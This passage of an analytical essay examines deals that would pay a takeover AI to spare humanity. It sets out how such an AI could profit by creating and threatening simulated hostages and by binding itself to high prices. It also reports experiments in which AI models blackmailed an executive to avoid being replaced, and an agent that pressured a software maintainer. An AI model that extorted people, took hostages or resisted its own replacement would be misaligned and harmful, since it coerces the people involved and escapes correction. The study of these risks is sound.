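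Suppose it costs an AI 0.1 units to create a simulated population and threaten it convincingly, and the payer gives 2 units for each population the AI spares. The 0.1 figure is a hundred times the rough estimate for keeping a digital copy of everyone on Earth, so it leaves plenty of room for error. Each new population earns the AI a profit of 1.9 units, so the AI keeps creating them until the payer's budget is gone. If the payer has set aside 1,000 units, the money runs out after 500 populations, when the AI has spent 50 units and made a profit of 950. The payer has spent its whole budget preventing 500 threats that nobody would have made if the payer were known never to pay.

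These terms are also bad for the real humans. Sparing them costs the AI 1 unit, so a payment of 2 units leaves a profit of 1, compared with 1.9 on a simulated population. If the payer's budget is limited, the AI profits more by letting the real humans die and collecting for one more simulated population instead.

The reward per population has to be more than 1 unit to protect the real humans, but less than 0.1 units to make creating hostages unprofitable. No reward can do both when creating a hostage population takes fewer resources than sparing the real one.

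The payer could instead pay once for each civilization that evolved on its own. At 10 units per civilization, the AI still gains 9 by sparing its humans, but it has no reason to simulate a population, which would use 0.1 units and earn nothing. The total payment then depends on how many civilizations have evolved, which the AI can't easily change. Matolcsi's single reward works in much the same way, since the AI would gain nothing by running extra copies.

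A patient AI might get around this rule by seeding a planet with life and waiting for a new civilization to evolve, provided the payer couldn't tell what it had done. If seeding the planet cost 3 units and sparing the inhabitants cost another 1, the AI would make 6 units each time. A more serious problem is that the rule covers only what the payer has promised to reward. An AI can still threaten to torture a simulated population unless it is paid 2 units, and if the payer gives in out of pity, creating hostages is as profitable as before. Paying once per civilization removes the incentive to create hostages only if AIs also expect the payer to refuse such demands, even when the simulated people can suffer.

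### Do the victims exist?

A takeover AI in another branch of the universe can't send the payer anything, so it can't prove that it has hostages with a photograph or phone call, as a kidnapper can. The payer would have to infer that the hostages exist from its own model of what such an AI would do. If the AI and the payer can meet, the AI can show that its simulation is running, but it might run it only during the inspection. The payer may also be unable to tell whether the simulated people are conscious.

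A threat can work even if the payer doubts that the victims exist or are conscious. *The Interests of Digital Minds*, an essay on Bostrom's website, describes two pest exterminators who are about to fumigate a sealed building when one of them hears what might be knocking. It would be reckless to assume the noise was the wind and go ahead, and the essay recommends similar caution about digital minds, especially where precautions are easy to take. An AI could exploit a payer who reasons this way. If the payer would give 20 units to protect a population that certainly exists and is conscious, it should be willing to give 2 units when it thinks the chance of this is 10 percent, and the AI might collect them without having simulated anyone.

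The payer could decide that simulated people don't count, but it may be simulated itself, and then it wouldn't count either. A participant in the *Superintelligence 12* discussion imagined 63 billion simulated humans alongside 7 billion who appear to be real. Someone equally likely to be any of them has a 90 percent chance of being simulated, and so of being excluded by that rule.

Demanding better proof that hostages are conscious can make things worse. Suppose an AI can fake a conscious population for 0.001 units of resources or create a real one for 0.1. If the payer gives 2 units on mere suspicion that the population is conscious, the AI will prefer to fake it, and the payer loses resources but nobody suffers. If the payer insists on proof that the AI can't fake, the AI has a reason to create real victims, because it would still profit by 1.9 units per population.

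Proof is more useful when the people existed before anyone thought of ransoming them. For example, if an AI killed a civilization but kept its people as digital copies, Matolcsi would reward the AI only if his own superintelligence assured him that the copies had experiences like those of the originals.

### Why an AI might not try it

These schemes work only if the AI predicts that a payer it has never met will give in. The payer will probably have its own superintelligence, which can foresee that giving 2 units per simulated population would lead to 500 of them, and can choose its terms accordingly. In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Soares argued that a sane AI would ignore a threat to mistreat simulated copies of it. If he is right, a superintelligent payer probably wouldn't give in to threats either.

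The AI also risks wasting what it spends on hostages. If creating a population costs 0.1 units and the payment is 2 units, creating one is worthwhile on average when the chance of payment is above 5 percent. But a payer that can predict the AI will not be frightened by a bluff, so the AI has to be willing to carry out the torture whenever the payer refuses. If that costs another 0.4 units, the chance of payment has to be above about 21 percent.

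An AI that threatens its original humans may also lose the honest reward. Suppose the AI spends 1 unit keeping the humans alive, whether or not it threatens them, and the usual reward for sparing them is 10 units, for a gain of 9. If it demands 900 instead, and the payer gives nothing to AIs whose threats fail, the threat is the better choice when its chance of success is above 10 in 900, or slightly more than 1 percent. Losing the honest reward would therefore deter the AI only if it were nearly certain that payers would refuse.

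The threat needs a higher chance of success if the AI might be in one of the payer's own simulations, because the payer can see the threat being prepared there and stop the AI, and the hostages may not be conscious. Matolcsi would prefer the humans in his simulations to have no experiences, or to be characters played by consenting actors from outside the simulation. If the AI thinks there is a two-thirds chance that it is in such a simulation, its threat has to succeed more than 3 percent of the time in the real world to be worth making, which is still a low threshold.

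Even if AIs do take hostages, the promise may not be the reason. An AI that understands how intelligent life evolves could guess, even without a promise, that many civilizations care about people like themselves and might pay to protect them. The promise adds evidence that some of them will pay AIs they have never met, which could sway an undecided AI. If the AI put the chance of payment for simulated hostages at 15 percent before it learned of the promise and 25 percent afterwards, it would pass the 21 percent it needs and start creating them. The promise could also lower the AI's estimate if it made equally clear that the payer gives nothing for people an AI has created in order to threaten them.

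## What does the record of ransoms and similar payments show?

People have paid ransoms for centuries, and more recently carbon markets have paid factories to destroy pollution. Researchers have tried to measure whether such payments lead to more of the harm that the payers wanted to stop. Their results conflict in places, partly because they can only estimate how many threats never happened, such as the number of kidnappings that a refusal to pay prevented.

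### Kidnapping

In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) give the strongest evidence that ransoms encourage kidnapping. They compared three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, which publicly refuse to pay; the European Union without Britain; and ten countries whose governments reportedly do pay, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain. They modeled the number of kidnappings as varying randomly around an underlying rate, and estimated when that rate shifted and how much it rose after terrorists won concessions. From 2001 to 2013, these concessions led to 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26 to 57 percent.

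Eight of the ten paying countries are also in the European Union group, so the results for the two groups largely describe the same kidnappings. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a study for the research organization RAND, reports that from 2001 to 2013 kidnappers won concessions in 23.8 percent of cases involving citizens of the ten paying countries and 10.7 percent of cases involving Americans. Before 2001 the American figure was 23.1 percent, higher than the paying countries' 20.2 percent. Other governments may have made some of the concessions in those earlier American cases, but in the 1980s the Reagan administration also secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages out of Lebanon. As the arms arrived, the kidnappers released some hostages and seized others, which gave them what Jenkins calls a "bank account" of people to trade.

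Jenkins, who has worked on hostage cases since the 1970s, finds little evidence that refusing to pay protects anyone. Between 1970 and 2016, according to a University of Maryland database, terrorists and other kidnappers took 356 Americans, 149 Britons, 143 French citizens and 108 Germans. Of these four countries, the two with the firmest policies against paying, the United States and Britain, had the most citizens taken. That may only be because more Americans and Britons travel to dangerous places. The numbers are also small, at about eight Americans a year, so even a large effect of policy would be hard to detect. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, which examined 1,185 Western hostages taken between 2001 and 2016, likewise found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were kidnapped.

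Both findings could be right. If kidnappers seize any foreigner within reach and learn the victim's nationality afterwards, a French ransom makes it more profitable to seize an American too. Ransoms could then cause many kidnappings without making the citizens of paying countries more likely victims than anyone else. Jenkins describes a 2015 study from West Point, the US military academy, which found that most of the jihadist kidnappings it examined looked opportunistic. The study left open the possibility that ransoms might have encouraged the groups to expand their operations. The model used by Brandt and colleagues, on the other hand, could overstate the effect of ransoms, because Al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa after 2001, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans.

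Refusing to pay also harms the people already in captivity. According to New America figures quoted by Jenkins, eight in ten European Union citizens held hostage by jihadist groups went free, compared with one in three Britons and one in four Americans. Brandt and colleagues estimate that concessions raised kidnappings of European Union citizens by 80 percent. Suppose jihadists take ten citizens a year from a country that refuses to pay. At the American rate, seven or eight of them never go free. If the country paid, the kidnappers would take 18 by that estimate, but at the European rate only three or four would never go free.

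This comparison is crude. It ignores the suffering of the eight extra captives and the attacks that the ransoms would finance, and jihadists may kill Americans out of hostility whatever the US government does. But it shows that paying can save lives on balance even if it encourages kidnapping, and a payer in a rescue deal would be relying on that.

Jenkins suggests that a policy of refusal might not deter kidnappers because they may not know about it, may not believe it, or may not care. Unknown perpetrators, probably mostly criminal gangs after cash, took 118 of the 356 Americans. A gang that expects money from a victim's family or employer has no reason to care what the US government would pay. Terrorists may also want publicity, or hostages to shield them from bombing, and they get these whether or not anyone pays.

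When a refusal does have an effect, it may shift the threat to someone else. In the early 1970s Argentina's government refused to bargain with urban guerrillas, who turned to kidnapping corporate executives instead. The companies paid, and demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Italy and Colombia later outlawed ransom payments for a time, with little apparent effect. Jenkins concludes that catching kidnappers and breaking up their groups reduces kidnapping more than any policy on payment. American families routinely pay ransoms for relatives kidnapped in the United States, yet the crime is uncommon there because the police usually catch the kidnappers.

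### Ransomware

Ransomware gangs steal or encrypt an organization's data and demand payment to restore it or keep it private. They attack far more often than kidnappers do, so a change in victims' willingness to pay should be easier to observe. According to Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026), which cites the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, victims' payments fell for the second year in a row in 2025, to about $820 million. Fewer than 30 percent of victims paid that year, the lowest share on record.

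The gangs have not responded by attacking less. *Ransomware is booming* (2026) describes more attacks in 2025 and a rise in the median payment from $12,738 to $59,556. If total income fell while attacks increased, the average attack earned less, but gangs evidently still found it worth making. A payment rate of 28 percent, the article's figure for 2025, can support a lot of crime when an attack takes little effort. It would also be enough for the AI that creates simulated hostages in the earlier example, since that AI needs only a 21 percent chance of payment to break even.

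Governments are now trying to reduce ransom payments by law. On December 3, 2026, Britain announced that it would ban hospitals, schools, councils and operators of critical infrastructure from paying. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world* argues that criminals will lose interest in targets that can't pay. The ban is not yet in force, and the government has given no timetable for it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms*. The United States may provide a better test. Covington's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026) notes that states including North Carolina and Florida already forbid public bodies to pay, so researchers could compare attacks on public bodies there with attacks on those in states without a ban.

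Many specialists doubt that the British ban will deter anyone. The defense think tank RUSI held a workshop in early 2025 for 38 people, mostly senior figures from industry. Some of them pointed out that most gangs attack whoever is vulnerable, and that British organizations are probably less than a tenth of the world's victims. RUSI's Jamie MacColl said in The Times' *Businesses banned from paying hackers’ ransoms to target cybercrime* (2025) that it would probably take a full ban to make criminals take notice.

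Suppose that 28 percent of victims pay, and that a ban then stops payments from 5 percent of victims, who would otherwise have paid as often as the rest. If gangs can't tell who the ban covers, the chance that an attack brings in money falls only to 26.6 percent, and the organizations under the ban are hardly any safer. If gangs can tell, they have a reason to leave those organizations alone and attack others, as the Argentine guerrillas did. The ban then protects the organizations it covers, partly at the expense of the others.

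### Buying people's freedom

In the 1990s, Western charities began buying the freedom of people enslaved during Sudan's civil war. Critics feared that the money would encourage slave raids. The economists Dean Karlan and Alan Krueger used a model of supply and demand to analyze the problem in a chapter of *Buying Freedom* (2007), edited by Appiah and Bunzl.

The effect of buying slaves' freedom depends on how easily raiders can capture more people. Macmillan's *Slave Redemption Works Best*, a textbook example, starts with slave owners buying 1,000 people at $15 each. Charities enter the market and push the price up to $50, at which owners want only 200. If raiders can't capture anyone else, the charities free the other 800. At the opposite extreme, where raiders can capture as many people as they like at $15 each, the price stays at $15 and owners still buy 1,000. If the charities buy 800,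 raiders capture 800 more people to sell to them.

Real markets should fall between these extremes. Bunzl, in *Fusion*, summarizes Karlan and Krueger as concluding that, under most circumstances, buying ten people's freedom leads to at most ten new enslavements and probably fewer. The charities' purchases raise the price, which drives away some of the buyers who would have kept people as slaves, so the charities probably do some good overall.

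Counting only the people who end up as slaves leaves out those whom raiders capture and hold until a charity arrives. Another chapter of the book, Carol Ann Rogers and Kenneth Swinnerton's *Slave Redemption When it Takes Time to Redeem Slaves*, includes them. In its model, buyers and sellers need time to find each other, so redemption can slow the flow of people into slavery while increasing the number captured. Both chapters rely on models, so they show what could have happened in Sudan but don't measure how many raids the charities' money caused.

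For a rescue deal, the models suggest a difference between an AI's original humans and any it simulates. The AI has only one original population, so paying for their lives resembles the first extreme, where raiders can't capture anyone else. Paying for simulated hostages resembles the second extreme, because the AI can create more of them at about the same cost each time. It may be even worse, because if the AI creates people only to threaten them, there are no other buyers that a higher price could drive away.

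### Paying factories to destroy a waste gas

In one case from carbon markets, the payer published its terms in advance, as in the rescue deal. Factories that make a refrigerant called HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, as waste. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, they could destroy the HFC-23 to earn carbon credits, which they could then sell. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* reports that destroying the equivalent of a tonne of carbon dioxide cost less than €1, while the price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008. According to Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015), income from credits could even exceed the cost of making the factory's main product, so it could be profitable to run a factory for its waste.

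Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss studied three Russian projects that earned credits for destroying HFC-23 or sulfur hexafluoride, both greenhouse gases. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* describes a dramatic rise in waste gas between 2008, when the credits began, and 2013. At least two of the plants didn't increase output of their main product to match, so business growth can't explain the extra waste. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that in 2011 the projects removed safeguards from their official documents and raised gas production to unprecedented levels. They had already been eligible for credits for three years, so removing the safeguards seems to have mattered more than the existence of a reward.

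Three projects are a small sample, and nobody has shown what their managers intended. Kollmuss said in The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’* that the researchers could point to the facts but could not prove fraud. Schneider's *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011) supports the same explanation. It found that refrigerant plants in developing countries produced significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits for destroying it. Because the study compares periods with and without credits, differences between plants are less likely to explain the result.

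A study by the research group Resources for the Future was less critical of the scheme in developing countries. It found that some plants received too many credits because they had increased production between 2001 and 2004, the years that officials would use to set their baselines. Other plants received too few, so the errors may have cancelled out. But even if the total was about right, some plants had raised their own baselines, much as an AI could change its own default to qualify for payment.

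### Blackmail by current AI models

Experiments show that current AI models can resort to blackmail, but not that a victim's willingness to give in makes them do it. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), researchers put 16 models in charge of email at a fictional company, where each model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, but no model did so when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict over goals. The researchers had written the story to make blackmail look like the only way out, and David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, complains in Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* that they designed the study to get this result. In a version that asked Opus 4 to judge whether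 the situation was real, it used blackmail 55.1 percent of the time when it stated that the situation was real and 6.5 percent when it stated that it was in a test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation, but warns that training on similar scenarios may not prevent misbehavior elsewhere. Training for good character doesn't always help either, since Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a small model on written principles and found that two of the three resulting versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original in the same evaluation. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe a case outside the laboratory in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer to pressure him into accepting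 code he had rejected. The 2025 experiments reveal little about how a takeover AI would respond to a promise of payment, because they varied the models' motives but not the executive's reputation for giving in, and because the models came across the compromising emails without having to create a hostage.

### What carries over to a takeover AI

Human kidnappers learn from past cases, and they try again when they hear, sometimes wrongly, that a government or company has paid. A takeover AI may make its decision only once, with no past payments to study, so it would have to predict what payers will do from its understanding of how they think. If it can do this well, two of Jenkins's reasons why refusal may not deter kidnappers no longer apply, because the AI would know the payer's policy and believe it. Refusal's weak record against kidnappers is therefore poor evidence of how well it would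 work against a good predictor. But a good predictor would also recognize every payer who would give in, so payment might encourage threats more than it encouraged kidnappings in Brandt and colleagues' study.

Jenkins's remaining reason, that kidnappers may not care about the policy, could still apply. An AI might threaten its humans to get something from another party, or because an extorter had hired it, and one payer's refusal wouldn't change that. The same is true if the AI, like the ransomware gangs, can't predict individual payers and can only guess how many would give in overall. A payer that provides 5 percent of the money the AI expects could reduce that amount by only 5 percent if it refused, and the AI might still harm people the payer cares about to collect from everyone else.

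Jenkins considers arrest the best deterrent, but it has no equivalent in a world that the AI controls, unless that world is one of the payer's simulations.

The waste-gas case probably applies best to AI, because the factory managers didn't need a history of payments or much insight into the payer's character. They could read the rules and compare the value of a credit with the cost of producing more gas. A takeover AI could do the same with a published promise, even if it had only one opportunity to collect.

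## Why might the two sides race to commit first?

The managers of the waste-gas plants had to accept the market price for their credits, but a takeover AI may try to set its own price. Any price between the AI's cost of 1 unit and the payer's limit of 1,000 leaves both better off, but within that range each extra unit the AI gets comes from the payer. Matolcsi's ten planets are probably near the bottom of the range, and an AI that understands the payer's position will see that it could ask for far more. Each side therefore gains by committing to a price first, which it can do by making itself unable to accept anything worse.

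### Binding oneself to a price

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling imagines a man buying a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows this, so the buyer can't convincingly threaten to walk away from a price of $17,000. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with someone else that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he loses. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. The seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

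The trick works only if the seller knows about the bet and hasn't already bound himself to a price of $19,000. Even then, the seller could undo it by paying the third party to cancel the bet. An AI that binds itself by rewriting its own code avoids this weakness because no third party is involved.

Schelling then supposes that a buyer and seller must bargain by letter, and that an offer becomes binding when its author signs it. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, and then there is no sale, although both wanted one. He adds that a bargainer can benefit from being known to be unreachable, since messages can't deter someone who can't receive them. In most versions of the rescue deal, neither side can receive messages from the other.

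In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), a researcher on AI risk, applies the idea to advanced AI. He considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to anyone who has already made a credible threat. When two of them meet, the first to commit can get nearly everything, so each wants to commit as early as possible. He compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, unless both do it at once.

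### A game with two prices

To see how much value a race could destroy, suppose each side must choose to be flexible or firm without knowing the other's choice. Two flexible sides share the gain of 999 units equally, which makes the price 500.5. A firm AI accepts nothing below 900, and a firm payer pays no more than 101. If only one side is firm, the flexible side agrees to the firm side's terms.

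| | Payer is flexible | Payer is firm at 101 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is flexible | AI gains 499.5, payer 499.5 | AI gains 100, payer 899 |
| AI is firm at 900 | AI gains 899, payer 100 | No deal, and the humans die |

If the AI were sure that the payer would be flexible, it should be firm, because it would get 899 instead of 499.5. If it were sure that the payer would be firm, it should be flexible, because it would get 100 instead of nothing. The payer is in the same position. The game therefore has two stable outcomes in which one side is firm, the other gives way and the humans live. But each side prefers the outcome in which it is the firm one, and they can't talk to each other to agree on which to choose.

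There is also an equilibrium in which each side is firm with some probability *q*. A side will randomize only if both options earn the same on average. Being firm earns 899 if the other side is flexible and nothing if it is firm, for an average of 899(1 − *q*). Being flexible earns 499.5 if the other side is flexible and 100 if it is firm, for an average of 499.5(1 − *q*) + 100*q*. The averages are equal when 399.5(1 − *q*) = 100*q*, so *q* is about 80 percent.

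Both sides are then firm about 64 percent of the time (80 percent of 80 percent), and in all those cases the humans die. Each side gains about 180 units on average, little more than a third of what two flexible sides would get. Neither side has to choose at random for this to happen, because the 80 percent could also be the share of AIs and payers that are firm, or how likely each side thinks the other is to be firm. A side should be firm whenever it thinks that likelihood is below 80 percent.

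The danger depends heavily on how much a firm side demands. If it leaves the other side *x* units of gain, the same calculation gives *q* = 1 − *x*/499.5.

| Gain left to the other side | Firm AI's price | Chance that each side is firm | Chance that the deal fails |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 990 | 98% | 96% |
| 100 | 900 | 80% | 64% |
| 250 | 750 | 50% | 25% |
| 400 | 600 | 20% | 4% |

A greedy demand is tempting because the side making it gains more if the other side gives in. But it also leaves the other side with almost nothing to lose by standing firm.

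These percentages illustrate how a race could ruin a deal that both sides want, but they rest on strong assumptions. Each side knows what the deal is worth to the other, has only two options, and can bind itself completely without giving anything up. Neither side gets a second chance, and nothing distinguishes the two. If both thought it obvious that payers set the price and AIs only accept or refuse it, the payer would be firm, the AI would accept, and the humans would live.

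### What economists have proved

In a model that Vincent Crawford published in 1982, bargainers can back down from a commitment, but each learns how costly this would be only after committing. Crawford proved that they can end in deadlock even if both are rational and both would gain from a deal. Each gambles that the other will find it easier to back down, and sometimes backing down proves too costly for both. According to *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), models in which everybody knows from the start how costly backing down would be instead predict that the bargainers will agree, and that commitments will typically affect only who gets how much.

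Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen (2008) studied bargainers who can pay a small fee to try to bind themselves to a demand. They ruled out every strategy that does worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does, then repeated this with the remaining strategies. If attempts to commit never fail, three outcomes survive. In two of them one side takes the entire gain, and in the third conflict is likely. If each attempt might fail, only one outcome survives, in which both sides try to commit and end up in conflict whenever both attempts succeed.

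Even a small chance that a commitment will fail gives both sides a reason to try to commit. If the opponent is certain to hold out for everything, a side that pays to commit wastes the fee. But if the opponent's commitment might fail, that side could win most of the gain by committing.

The probability of conflict in that outcome is the square of the probability that an attempt to commit holds. The deal fails 25 percent of the time if half of all attempts hold, and 81 percent of the time if 90 percent do. This result implies that better technology for keeping commitments would make failure more likely. An AI that can alter its own code can probably bind itself more reliably than a trade union or a government can.

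A stalemate doesn't have to be permanent. Dutta (2024), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, models bargainers who can keep negotiating and can make concessions at a penalty. They either agree at once or hold out for a while before conceding. How firmly a side can commit depends on the demands, much as in the table above, where a greedier demand makes the other side more likely to be firm. But a takeover AI that kills its humans can no longer offer to spare them if it changes its mind. Delay could help only if the AI kept them alive in the meantime, or stored their minds, and if the two sides could learn that they had failed to agree.

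There may also be many payers. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* extends this kind of model to larger groups. It finds that wasteful outcomes are always possible when everyone has to agree, but never occur in equilibrium when a majority is enough. A rescue deal is somewhere between these cases. The AI has to agree, but the payers don't need to be unanimous, because any group of them that offers enough can save the humans. One stubborn payer would then do little harm, although each might hold back in the hope that the others will pay.

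### People who could commit

Chlaß and Miettinen tested some of these predictions in a laboratory experiment in which pairs of people had to divide 12 euros. One member of each pair, the proposer, suggested a division. The other, the responder, set the smallest amount they would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing.

In one version, the responder could announce a binding minimum before the proposer made an offer. A selfish responder should demand 10 euros, since the proposer would get only 2 without a deal, but responders committed to about half of the money or slightly more. In another version, both players could commit at the same time, so a race could lead to deadlock, but they again settled close to an even split. In the late rounds of both versions, almost every pair reached a deal. Pairs who could not commit in advance kept losing money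 through rejected offers.

This is encouraging, but the players shared an idea of fairness that the AI and the payer may lack, and half of 12 euros was easy to work out. Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity explain the results best. A paperclipper has no such concern of its own, although it might imitate one if it expected payers to refuse anything else. The two sides also might not agree that 500.5 units is the fair price. A payer might think that the AI should get slightly more than its costs, as a competitive seller would, while the AI might compare its price with what the lives are worth to the payer.

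### Going first without communicating

Schelling's buyer goes first by making his bet before the seller can bind himself. *The Commitment Races problem* points out that the order of events in time doesn't matter when two parties can't communicate. An agent then goes first by settling its own policy before it has worked out the other's. Even a payer that lives a billion years after the takeover can go first if it decides what it will give before it studies what takeover AIs demand, and if the AI predicts that decision and treats it as fixed.

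Suppose the AI studies payers before deciding what to ask for. It concludes that they will never give more than 101 units, so its best response is to accept 101. But payers who can predict this reasoning have a reason to hold firm at 101. The AI would have done better to commit to demanding 900 without studying payers, provided that they then studied it and found that nothing could change its demand. Each side therefore has a reason to stop thinking about the other early.

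Being more intelligent doesn't necessarily help in a commitment race. In the comments on his post, Kokotajlo described an ignorant agent that commits to a plan that suits it and will fight anyone who resists. A more knowledgeable opponent can foresee this, and if it cares only about consequences, it goes along with the plan. Another commenter thought that such tactics would rarely matter between superintelligences, because the stronger could take what it wanted, but made an exception for acausal trade between universes, where neither side can reach the other. Most rescue deals are of this kind.

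An agent that commits early is likely to commit to something foolish. Kokotajlo gives the example of two AIs that each resolve to punish anyone who makes an unfair demand. One defines fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. When they meet many years later, they go to war because their definitions of fairness differ.

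The two rules can also give different prices for a rescue deal. In the game above, both set the price at 500.5. But suppose the payer values the humans at 1,000 units and owns only 400. The Nash solution sets the price at 400, which is all the payer has. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution takes into account that the AI could gain at most 399 and the payer at most 999, and sets the price at about 286, which gives each of them 71 percent of its maximum gain. If the AI has resolved never to accept less than 400 and the payer has resolved never to pay more than 286, the humans die because the two parties used different formulas, even though both were trying to be fair.

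### Why a rescue deal encourages early commitments

Matolcsi's early deadline requires the AI to bind itself permanently before it is smart enough to tell whether it is in a simulation, so it must commit while it still knows little about who might reward it. Kokotajlo thinks AIs' ability to alter their own code is a reason to expect more devastating commitments from them than from people, who can rarely make a resolution they are unable to break.

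If the AI adopts only the rule that Matolcsi asks for, the deadline helps the payer, because the AI can't raise its price later. But an AI that is about to rewrite itself could also add a price, resolving to spare the humans only if it expects at least 900 units in return. As with a threat against its humans, demanding 900 units is a better bet than accepting 10, even if the chance that payers will give in is only slightly above 1 percent.

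Matolcsi can't simply remove the deadline, because it is also what keeps humans safe in worlds that aren't simulations.

The payer is under less time pressure, but if it plans to simulate AI takeovers, it will learn much about what such AIs demand, which exposes it to threats. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025 ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence), begins with a story about this danger. A happy civilization with an aligned superintelligence simulates alternative versions of its history, and in half of them an AI that wants paperclips takes over. That AI has guessed that somebody may be watching, and it threatens to one day simulate and torture the watchers unless they make paperclips. Switching off the simulation wouldn't help, because AIs like it exist elsewhere. The civilization inspects the AI's code, finds that the threat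 is sincere, and gives in. Eventually it even agrees to die out so that more of its matter can be made into paperclips.

According to the post, the civilization's mistake was to run the simulations before binding itself not to give in. A payer in a rescue deal could make the same mistake if it decides how much to give only after watching thousands of AIs refuse anything less than 900 units, because this lets the AIs commit first.

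### Would sensible agents race?

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races happen only between agents who behave foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. If another player demands $6 of a $10 prize that Yudkowsky thinks they should share equally, he would refuse just often enough that the demand earns less on average than asking for $5. Committing earlier wouldn't help the other player, because Yudkowsky's response doesn't depend on who committed first. He is especially suspicious of any theory that implies the less capable thinker should win.

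Kokotajlo largely agreed that truly rational agents would probably cope, but he worries that the AIs people actually build may not be rational in this sense. Under the standard theories that an expert would recommend today, an agent makes the best response to whatever the other side does, and a committed opponent can exploit that. An AI might pick up this approach early, from its designers or its surroundings, and reason its way into the race before it could switch to a better way of thinking. This is a real concern for the paperclipper, which cares only about how many paperclips it ends up with.

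Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, was less confident than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. He had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and he didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one simple game into a general rule. Yudkowsky conceded that he doesn't know how to solve a basic problem here. He had meant to describe what a solution would have to look like.

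Other readers suggested ways to avoid the race. One proposed commitments with exceptions, such as "I will hold out for 900 unless I find that the payer had already bound itself to less." Kokotajlo answered that somebody still has to choose the exceptions, and that making one for opponents who are already committed amounts to giving in to them. Another reader noted that a driver in Chicken can defeat the steering wheel trick by wearing a blindfold, since it is pointless to make a commitment the other driver can't see. Kokotajlo replied that the blindfolded driver has also committed himself, to acting on whatever he believed beforehand.

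Kokotajlo is nevertheless fairly optimistic. He expects many AIs to start out with defenses against exploitation, as people do, and bullying isn't worthwhile when most potential victims resist it. He also suggests that an AI could avoid thinking in detail about hostile agents until it has found good principles for bargaining.

### Does updateless reasoning end the race?

An agent that follows updateless decision theory may seem to have no need to rush to commit, because it can wait, learn whatever it wants, and then do what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

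Martín Soto, who has worked on the theory, argued in 2024 that this doesn't end the race. An agent that lets its choice depend on what the other side does can avoid a clash, but the other side can then steer it. Ignoring the other side prevents this but may lead to a clash. The agent has to use its early beliefs to decide whether to take the other side's actions into account.

In the price game, those beliefs alone can doom the humans. Suppose the AI and the payer both reason updatelessly, and each starts out thinking the other is 70 percent likely to be firm. Being firm is then worth about 270 units on average, compared with 220 for being flexible, so both choose to be firm and the deal is certain to fail. If each had started out thinking the other was 90 percent likely to be firm, both would have been flexible and shared the gain.

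Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it can learn anything and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said the hard part is deciding which facts should affect the agent's choice. Agents with different early beliefs will decide this differently, and he saw no good reason to expect most superintelligences to start from compatible beliefs.

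Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will solve the problem by itself. A smarter player finds it easier to beat a human at Go, but not to beat a copy of itself. Bargaining may be more like playing the copy, since smarter agents get better both at cooperating and at getting a little more than their share. He thinks it less than 50 percent likely that superintelligences will mostly adopt the same strongly updateless outlook and coordinate easily. If he is right, this is a further problem for the rescue deal, because the insurance argument for paying depends on both sides viewing the bargain from much the same standpoint.

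In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2023) points out that intelligent agents may fight even though fighting is wasteful, because a gamble can be reasonable when an agent makes it and still turn out badly for everyone. For example, an AI that thinks payers will probably give way may rationally demand 900 units, even though it would regret the demand if the payer held firm.

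DiGiovanni also thinks that people draw the wrong lesson from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both be better off cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Agents that can read each other's code can solve it by promising to cooperate if the other does, because they already agree on the outcome they want. An AI and a payer may both want a deal but disagree about the price, and being able to keep promises doesn't settle which price to promise.

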